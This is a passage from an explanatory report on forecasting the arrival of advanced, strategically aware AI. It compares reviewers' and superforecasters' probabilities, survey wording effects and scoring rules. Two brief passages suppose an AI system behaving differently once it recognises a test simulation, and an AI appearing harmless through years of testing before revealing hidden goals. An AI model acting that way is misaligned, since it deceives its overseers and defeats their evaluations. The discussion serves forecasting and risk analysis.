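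Strategic awareness is even harder to test, because examiners would need to observe a system in situations where it could gain or lose power, and they cannot safely create many of those outside a simulation. A system that recognised the simulation might behave differently in it, so a more aware system could appear less aware.

### A sample question for APS systems

One way to turn Carlsmith's three clauses into a question would be as follows.

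By 31 December 2035, will someone have run an AI system that meets all the criteria below? The system may contain many models, but the same models and software must take every test. To test capability, the system has one year to complete 20 research projects in machine learning or computer security without human help, from choosing the problem to writing up the result. Specialists who do not know whose work they are reading compare each project with one by a leading human team that worked without AI, and they must prefer the system's project at least 12 times. To test planning, the system pursues a set goal in each of 20 unfamiliar simulated environments, and halfway through, examiners change a fact so that the obvious course of action will fail. The system must reach its goal at least 15 times, but no more than five times in equivalent trials without time to deliberate. To test awareness,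 the system runs a simulated company while examiners vary who controls its budget, its computing power and its off switch, without drawing attention to the changes. Analysts who see only its plans and actions must be able to identify the arrangement as often as they can for experienced human managers. Three examiners independent of the developer, named when the question opens, inspect the full records and decide by majority. The arrival date is the day the tested version first ran. Forecasters should allow for bans, wars and other interruptions.

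Carlsmith's premise requires only that such a system be feasible, but this question requires someone to run one and pay for a year of tests. If nobody does, the answer is "no" regardless of what AI can do. The capability test covers two fields, so a system that excelled only at political strategy would fail it. The specialists may also choose wrongly, because it can take years to see which research mattered.

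The planning test uses Garfinkel's stricter sense of planning, in which more time to think improves the decision. A system that did all its planning in a single pass could meet Carlsmith's definition but fail this test. The awareness test is the weakest of the three. A system might react to a change in its budget from habits learned from business texts, and so pass without having any model of power. A developer might also have trained a fully aware system to ignore its off switch, leaving the analysts less to detect. Even a system that passed all three tests might not use its awareness when planning its research.

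### Which thresholds must come first

Adding a criterion to a question can only delay its resolution or leave the date unchanged. More generally, if reaching threshold A entails having reached threshold B, then P(A by year *t*) ≤ P(B by year *t*), because every future in which A has happened by then is also one in which B has. A's median year therefore cannot be earlier than B's.

The entailment has to come from the definitions, because expecting B to come first is itself a forecast. Both probabilities must also use the same arrival event and assumptions.

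| Thresholds | Does an ordering follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI and advanced capability | Yes, HLMI cannot be likelier | Beating people at every task includes the powerful ones |
| TED-AI (November wording) and advanced capability | Yes, TED-AI cannot be likelier | Virtually all tasks must include some powerful ones |
| HLMI and APS | No | HLMI does not require planning or awareness, and APS does not require every task |
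| TED-AI and APS | Not strictly | Expert performance strongly suggests planning and awareness but does not define them |
| TED-AI and Superhuman AI Researcher | Not strictly | TED-AI might cost too much for a company to rely on |
| Superhuman AI Researcher and Automated Coder | Not strictly | A company's engineers do work that its researchers do not |
| Automated Coder and APS | No | Replacing engineers does not require outperforming the best humans, and APS does not require coding |
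| Transformative AI and APS | No | Many narrow systems could transform the economy, and an APS system could stay in a laboratory |
| HLMI and Metaculus "general" AI | No | Different machines could do different tasks, while Metaculus requires one system |
| "General" and "weakly general" AI | No | Only the weakly general list includes the Atari game |

The names make the last pair easy to get wrong. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* places the 2022 tournament's "advanced AI" question between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. The tournament's question required a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, show broad knowledge, program at interview level and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ranking is a reasonable judgement of difficulty, but it isn't a strict ordering, because a system could meet the criteria of the general Metaculus question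 without ever learning the game.

Forecasters sometimes break the rule even when only the date differs. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual record by more than 15%. When asked about growth of that size by 2100, with no mention of AI, they gave a median of 3%. Domain experts gave 15% and 5%. A cumulative probability cannot fall over time, so each group's figure for 2100 should be at least as high as its figure for 2070.

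### Forecasts with conditions attached

Forecasts of APS systems sometimes include the condition "barring pre-APS catastrophe", which excludes futures where an event such as a nuclear war stops AI development first. Suppose a forecaster gives APS systems a 90% chance by 2070 on that condition, and puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10%. If the catastrophe would prevent APS systems from arriving by 2070, the unconditional probability is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

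Two of Samotsvety's forecasters gave no year by which AGI would be 90% likely, because they thought the risk of other catastrophes made it only 80–90% likely ever to arrive. Less extreme events matter for nearer dates. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan.

Slowdowns call for a fuller calculation, because they usually delay arrival without preventing it:

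P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

If a forecaster thinks arrival by some year is 60% likely without a slowdown and 20% likely with one, and that a slowdown is 25% likely, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Someone who quoted 60% as the overall forecast would overstate the probability by ten percentage points.

For some time, the AI Futures Project left unclear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 it decided to forecast what will happen if AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considered more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown was. Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate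 slowdown". Read literally, this assumption is weaker because it allows for unintended slowdowns, such as one caused by a war that cut off the supply of chips.

Carlsmith's 65% estimate has no such condition, so it has to reflect the chance that an early ban on research keeps APS systems from becoming feasible before 2070. The two Metaculus questions are also unconditional, so forecasters have to account for regulation and war when they predict dates.

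Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because nobody can score one if its condition fails. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If companies took that advice, nobody could score the forecast.

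## What reviewers and superforecasters said about arrival by 2070

Two groups have estimated the probability of Carlsmith's timing premise as he worded it, that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Open Philanthropy asked researchers in several fields to review his report, and the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premise. In both groups, estimates ranged from 10% or less to over 90%. All these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, so none reflects the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

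### The twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for "rough subjective probabilities" and explained the term with a bet. A reviewer who thinks arrival is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if APS systems arrive by 2070. Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers, while an academic economist kept theirs private.

| Reviewer | Field | Arrival by 2070 |
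|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | Philosophy | 10% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | 25% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | 55% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | 75% |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | 75% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecasting | 77% |
| Nate Soares | AI safety | 85% |
| Anonymous | Software engineering, in an AI research team | 90% |
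| Anonymous | Academic computer science | Over 99% (possibly over 0.99%) |

The reviewers' median is 70%, or 65% if the computer scientist meant 0.99%. Both are close to Carlsmith's own figure. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and a different dozen might have had a different median, so the reviewers' reasons are more useful than their median.

Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected to understanding how to build an APS system. He also doubted that people would teach AI its goals with anything as crude as training data. If he is right, scaling up the systems of 2021 would not be enough without a conceptual advance. The anonymous engineer raised the similar possibility that AI might not become much more capable until people could control its decisions better, but still gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2070. The idea therefore supports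 a late date only for someone who also expects the advance to take a long time.

Aschenbrenner gave APS systems a 25% probability, much lower than his probability for "very powerful/human-level AI in general", because he thought strategic awareness would be hard to achieve. He took it to involve long-range planning, such as appearing harmless through extensive testing and years of use before revealing hidden goals, and he thought this much harder to build than a human-level language model. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would have to be fairly sophisticated, and replied that he was already forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model. But his definition requires only that a system's models represent the effects of gaining power with reasonable accuracy. A system could meet that requirement and still be bad at deceiving people, so Aschenbrenner's 25% seems to apply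 to a stricter threshold than Carlsmith's.

Garfinkel wrote "30%" on Open Philanthropy's form and gave no reason. His doubts about modular networks and his strict sense of planning suggest a possible reason, since the premise can come true in fewer ways if only unified systems that plan in that sense count. He also thought it an open question whether simple designs would develop powerful planning through training alone.

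Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that many obstacles to general AI had disappeared. Fifteen years earlier, people had said it was far off because machines could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Machines had since done nearly all of these things, and sceptics could no longer name a concrete task that machines had to master first. He also thought that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go.

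Carlsmith found this appealing but was less sure. He pointed out that neuroscience had made impressive progress for over 50 years and might still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain. He also doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to recognise the remaining hurdles, in which case being unable to name them shows little. Soares partly answered this by saying that good theorem proving and good programming were very close to full AGI. AI can now do both to a high standard, so that claim is being tested. Soares's 85% needs adjusting before it is compared with the other estimates, because he said he was using his own concept of dangerous AI, which does not require strategic awareness.

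Soares offered to bet on his timelines. Carlsmith was open to betting but wanted to work out his own view first, because he had relied mostly on other people's work for the report. The 65% therefore depends more on the outside estimates he cited than a reader might assume from its place in the argument.

### A second point on Carlsmith's curve

Kokotajlo's median was 2030, which he defended in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He asked what AI developers could build with a trillion times the computing power then available and no new ideas. He argued that if this would probably be enough for transformative AI, a million times might well be enough too, because nobody can distinguish finely between two such outlandish scenarios. Given how fast developers were adding computing power, he expected it to grow by a factor of 100,000 to a million in a decade.

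Carlsmith accepted the structure of Kokotajlo's argument but used lower probabilities. He put 65% on a trillion-fold increase being enough and 25% on a million-fold increase, which gave him about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. His report had given only a figure for 2070, which was also 65%. Together, his estimates for 2030 and 2070 imply a 45% chance that APS systems arrive between those years and a 35% chance that they arrive later or never.

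Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both expected larger language models to keep improving at predicting text and passing tests. They disagreed about whether a model that did both very well would be an APS system, and they couldn't settle this with test scores. Kokotajlo thought the gap between 20% and 50% was too small to affect decisions, while Carlsmith thought it could matter a good deal, especially if early arrival is more dangerous.

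### The Good Judgment project

The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, initiated the superforecasters' review in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract for forecasts on Carlsmith's premises and, separately, on when AGI would arrive.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, reviewed the report individually. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answer.

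| First answer on arrival by 2070 | With AI expertise | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 2 | 3 |
| 35% | 1 | 1 |
| 60–70% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% or more | 5 | 4 |

The first answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. Nobody chose a figure between 35% and 60%, where someone with no idea might be expected to answer. The median was 75% among those with AI expertise and 60% among the rest, but both extremes appear in both groups, so expertise explains little of the disagreement.

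Three of the five forecasters who doubted Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, were confident in his second, that there would be strong incentives to build them once they were feasible. One AI expert gave 10% for feasibility and 100% for incentives, another gave 9% and 95%, and a forecaster without AI expertise gave 20% and 90%. The other two doubted both premises. One gave 5% and 50%, and the other gave 15% and 20%.

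Some respondents instead thought APS systems were likely to be feasible but doubted that there would be strong incentives to build them. One forecaster without AI expertise gave 90% to feasibility and 40% to strong incentives, and an AI expert gave 70% and 30%. Multiplying each pair gives probabilities of 36% and 21% that APS systems will be both feasible and well worth building.

By May 2023 the group's median had risen from 67.5% to 80%. Discussion may have persuaded some of the doubters, but the group had also gained members, and in the meantime OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The published medians don't show how much each of these contributed, so the rise is weak evidence that debate leads superforecasters to expect early arrival.

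### Why APS systems came out twice as likely as AGI

In the same final round, the group put AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, so it considered APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had expected human-level AI first and APS systems some time later.

The AGI questions follow those of a prize competition that the Future Fund announced in 2022, and use the same dates, January 2043 and January 2100. The fund's own probabilities were 20% for 2043 and 60% for 2100, and it offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to lower the 2043 figure to 10% or raise it to 45%. The superforecasters agreed with the fund about 2100, and their estimate for 2043 was close to 10%.

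The Future Fund used "AGI" to mean a world where cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour. For every job a human can do, there is a program that can do it for $25 an hour or less, though different jobs may need different programs. The definition includes companies run entirely by AI.

This is a far higher bar than Carlsmith's. A system that outperformed every human at hacking could have advanced capability even if AI could not replace surgeons or electricians. If "any job" includes physical jobs, AGI also requires capable, inexpensive robots. Price matters too, since a government might be able to afford to run an APS system that cost thousands of dollars an hour.

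Some simple arithmetic shows how much work these differences have to do. Suppose that one person held all the group's final views. Since AGI exists by 2070 in only 40% of this person's possible futures, it can coincide with feasible APS systems in at most 40%. Therefore:

P(AGI by 2070, given APS feasible by 2070) ≤ 40% / 80% = 50%

A small part of the 40-percentage-point gap comes from how the two forecasts define arrival. Carlsmith's premise requires only that someone could build an APS system, whereas AGI has to exist. The group put 80% on APS systems being feasible and 90% on strong incentives to build them if they were, so its probability for both was about 72%. If strong incentives always led someone to build a system by 2070, the difference between "feasible" and "exists" would explain about eight of the 40 points. Bans and delays might explain a few more, and the different levels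 of capability must explain the rest.

That is plausible for 2070, because in many of the futures where APS systems are feasible by then, they may become feasible only in the 2060s, leaving little time to automate nursing and plumbing.

The figure for 2100 is harder to defend. The group gave AGI only a 60% chance by then, so in at least 20 of the 80 percentage points for APS systems, AGI still does not exist in 2100. If APS systems are feasible by 2070, then, there is at least a one-in-four chance that AI will still be unable to do every job at the stated price in 2100. APS systems that excelled at science and engineering could presumably help automate the remaining jobs. The figures do not contradict each other, because war, regulation or persistently high costs could still hold AGI back, and an APS system might excel only at persuasion. But one in four seems high for all of these possibilities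 combined.

Carlsmith noted that the two forecasts are technically compatible, but left open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. The gap is the difference between two group medians, so it may not match any individual forecaster's opinion. The published individual answers cover his premises but not AGI, so nobody can check from them whether the same people held both views.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a similar gap among superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. They gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI", judged by a list of tests, by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Their AGI question also asked about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, but it counted a "comparably profound transformation" too, so it was if anything easier to satisfy than the Future Fund's description. Yet their 13% was about a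 third of the Good Judgment group's 40%.

Superforecasters in two projects thought that replacing all human labour would take much longer than building very capable AI, which suggests that the gap reflects a real belief. But the two projects' forecasts for nearly the same event differed threefold, which is a reason to distrust the size of the gap. The machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also gave much lower probabilities when asked about the automation of labour than when asked about a logically similar milestone. Any mention of jobs may make people more cautious. The APS premise may instead have raised forecasts, because it came with a long report supporting it and Carlsmith's own estimate of 65%.

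### How far to defer

Carlsmith wrote about the results in October 2023. He compared them with his original 65% and gave no new figure for arrival. He gave three reasons for moving only somewhat towards the superforecasters: their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The last reason concerns the overall risk, which they put at 1% and he had put at 5%, so it gives him no grounds for discounting their timing forecast, which was higher than his.

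His doubt about long-range questions is well founded. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the tournament that earned superforecasters their reputation. An American intelligence research agency ran it from 2011 to 2015. Its hundreds of questions mostly concerned geopolitical events less than a year away, and nobody has a comparable record on questions that take half a century to resolve.

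Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* accepts that certain teams of forecasters do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but says the claim that they beat experts needs separate evidence. One early result on AI favored the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' median was $65 million. GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million in 2023.

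One reason to defer more is that, as Carlsmith conceded, much of the skill in forecasting may lie in how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to put into an argument. If so, the lack of new arguments in the reviews is a poor reason to ignore the numbers. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that superforecasting is a team process whose signal comes from aggregation. On that view, the 80% from May 2023 deserves more trust than any single review, even a well-argued one.

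Carlsmith accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least somewhat less worried. How much less depends on how strongly he had expected them. The blogger Scott Alexander was similarly placed in *The Extinction Tournament*, having put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, far above what the 2022 tournament's participants gave, while admitting that such tournaments "seem trustworthy". By the same reasoning, anyone who would have lowered Carlsmith's 65% for the timing premise on hearing that the superforecasters said 50% should raise it on hearing that they said 80%.

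How much to raise it depends partly on how much effort the forecasters made. One participant in the 2022 tournament told Carlsmith that their subgroup had barely debated and that most superforecasters in it had not engaged with the arguments in depth. The Good Judgment forecasters at least wrote reviews of a long report before they saw one another's answers, so their APS figure is the better supported of the two projects' forecasts.

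But deferring to the group gives different dates for different systems. Someone who does so will expect APS systems well before 2070 and AGI around 2085, if the group's probability of AGI rises evenly between 2070 and 2100. These opinions also date from May 2023. Some forecasters have since changed their minds within months. In 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029, after only three months.

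## How the form of the question changes the answer

Carlsmith estimates the probability that it will be feasible to build APS systems by a fixed year, 2070. He could instead have fixed a probability and estimated the year, such as the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Both questions concern the same cumulative probability curve, so a forecaster with settled beliefs who gives 50% for 2045 should also name 2045 when asked for the 50% date. In surveys, AI researchers don't answer the two forms consistently, and a change of wording can move the date by decades.

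### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

The best evidence comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which began with the 2016 survey that Carlsmith cited. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

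The team randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers. Respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, at about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, at about 2057. Respondents were assigned to a format at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave a combined date of 2047.

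The combined date in the 2022 survey was 2060, so it moved by 13 years during a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The choice of format made a larger difference, 17 years. Two forecasts may therefore differ by a decade or so without any disagreement about AI if one forecaster was asked for a year and the other for a probability.

One possible explanation is that respondents who suspect HLMI will never arrive can express this more easily when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. They can give a low probability for every period, but if asked for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely, they have to name one or write something like "never", as some did. The periods listed may also suggest which dates are reasonable.

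Carlsmith and the Good Judgment superforecasters gave probabilities for a fixed year. If they share the researchers' tendency, they would have seemed more confident of early arrival if asked for dates instead. But superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than most researchers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys found a much larger effect when they changed what the machines had to do. Some respondents answered about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about the "full automation of labor", which requires that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

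| Survey | HLMI: 10% year | HLMI: 50% year | Full automation: 10% year | Full automation: 50% year | Gap between 50% years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only 97 people answered the full-automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023, so the rise and fall of the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts may mean little. The gap's size and direction are harder to dismiss. The 2023 respondents collectively put full automation about 70 years after HLMI. But if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI.

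Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before people answered the question about full automation, they had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular surgeon at work may make automation seem more distant than thinking about "every task" does.

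Respondents' own examples count against another possible explanation, that they thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. They most often named computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, as likely to be among the last categories automated. AI has since advanced fastest in those fields.

A third approach is to ask about past progress instead of a date. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation when researchers were asked directly. The projection is fairly close to the HLMI answer, which is some reason to trust that answer over the full-automation one, although the projection covers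 one area of AI at a time and assumes a steady pace.

Not every change of wording matters this much. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed researchers in 2019 using a looser definition, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The researchers' combined 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 survey's date of 2061 for every task. Respondents seem to have barely reacted to a threshold that was easier to meet, yet they reacted strongly to the word "occupation", which suggests that many were answering from a general impression of the question.

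For APS systems, the HLMI dates are more useful than the full-automation dates, because Carlsmith's premise concerns capability at particular tasks and does not require machines to replace any profession. But the full-automation dates show that neither set is very reliable.

### How old the survey evidence is

These surveys are now out of date. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI had solved such problems by late 2026. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran a fourth survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of the field, still took its HLMI dates from the 2023 survey.

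The low response rate probably did not distort those dates much. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were about 16% less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI to arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

Surveying a different population has a far larger effect. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a survey of people who had volunteered forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI characterises them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. People who choose to forecast AI progress are likely to think it is moving fast.

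### The persuasion tournament

A survey records what people think before anyone has challenged them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument would bring forecasters' answers closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read summaries of other teams' reasoning and could revise its forecasts again. Participants could earn money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

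The tournament's main AGI question, with Nick Bostrom as judge, used the fixed-years format. The superforecasters' median probability that he would have affirmed that AGI existed was 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077.

When a later question described AGI as cheap AI that could replace human labour, the same superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070, though they had given Bostrom's verdict a 21% chance by 2050. The lower figure is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents were also cautious in predicting when occupations would be automated.

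The experts generally expected powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer on the danger from AI, the tournament's main subject. One reason may be that many participants never really debated it, which one participant told Carlsmith was the case in their own subgroup. Another is that the evidence that would settle the question was decades away, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

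### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people about once a month over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, notes that little work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI. At its launch in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the panel's members stay largely the same, a change in its answers is better evidence that people have changed their minds than a difference between two separate surveys.

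Each wave has its own theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and produced the newest results on AI's arrival. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which was about catastrophes and cybercrime instead.

In the eighth wave, panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave dates for this, assuming it would happen. LEAP defines AGI as commercially available systems that outperform 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work.

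This two-part format lets doubters record their doubt separately, which the fixed-probabilities format does not, but it also makes the result easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Multiplying the chance of agreement by the conditional probability for each date gives a rough overall curve.

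| By the end of | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On this curve the experts reach 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050. The date is approximate because the calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional date was slightly earlier, 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then. That is nearly twice the chance that the tournament's superforecasters had given to Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. The increase presumably reflects both four years of progress in AI and the change of definition and judge.

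The definition is not entirely consistent. A footnote in the institute's article describes the AGI question as being about a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

Another question in the same wave shows how much forecasts can rise when the description is easier to accept. Panellists divided their probability among levels of impact AI might have by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. The institute reports that experts on average put 35% on level 9 or above, and superforecasters 31.5%. Because the agricultural revolution is one of the benchmarks for transformative AI, these are close to forecasts of transformative AI by 2040. The tournament's superforecasters had given 3.8% by 2070 when the question defined it as world output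 growing by 15% in a year. The newer figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and they date from 2026. Even so, progress in AI seems very unlikely to account for an eightfold rise with a deadline 30 years earlier. People can more easily agree that AI will be as important as farming than predict a growth rate the world economy has never reached.

The organisers of a panel can misread its answers too. In LEAP's first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. But a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", and so sees no chance of it winning a majority,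 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to how the institute had worded and presented the question. The institute then corrected its report, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

The critic also cites a 2023 survey in which the institute asked for the risk of human extinction in different ways and got answers that differed by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues explain that the respondents were college graduates, who gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. Estimates of when AI will arrive have not shown so large an effect. But the finding is a reason for caution about very small probabilities, such as a 1% chance of arrival within a few years, because respondents may have little sense of the difference between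 one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

### Rewards that come too late

Careless answers would matter less if forecasters had something to lose by them. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is a common example. It takes the stated probability *q*, subtracts 1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. For a forecaster whose true belief is *p*, the expected score is

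p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 65% but says 90% adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the expected score.

Suppose a sponsor pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times the score. That exaggeration would then cost the forecaster $6.25 on average. If the question is about APS systems by 2070 and the sponsor pays at the end of that year, the loss is worth about 73 cents today at 5% interest. An honest forecast still has the highest expected payment, but the difference would hardly cover an afternoon's research, and some forecasters will die before the sponsor pays.

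Paying as soon as the answer is known creates a different problem. "Yes" can become certain as soon as an APS system is feasible, but "no" can't be certain until 2070. A forecaster might believe there is a 50% chance of arrival, and that arrival would come in 2036 if it comes at all. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 2036 is worth about 61 cents now, and one paid in 2070 about 12 cents. This forecaster gives about five times as much weight to the score in the futures where AI arrives, and would do best to report 84%, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. The sponsor can correct this by adding interest to late payments, but forecasters would have to trust that the sponsor will still exist in 2070.

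Organisers can also ask questions that resolve sooner. In the same wave as its AGI question, LEAP asked how long a software task an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Such quick feedback shows which forecasters are paying attention, but accuracy about software tasks in 2026 doesn't guarantee accuracy about APS systems in 2070.

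### Predicting the other group

Reciprocal scoring removes the wait by scoring forecasters against one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set it out as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Members of each team share their research and discuss the question.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
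4. As soon as both teams have finished, the organiser pays each forecaster according to how close that prediction was.

Nobody has to know the true answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If every forecaster expects the others to look for the truth, the obvious answer to choose is the most accurate one anyone can work out.

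Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on a number without careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, none of them gains by changing alone. Bob and Charlie have no reason to settle on the first two answers if they know that Anna always does the serious modelling, because they can then win only by matching her. They must also believe that anyone who does the modelling will reach the same number.

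The method did well in a test on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, after exclusions, to predict quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices at the end of the month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes awarded at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate for practical purposes, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which considered the whole range each person gave, the first group did slightly better than the second.

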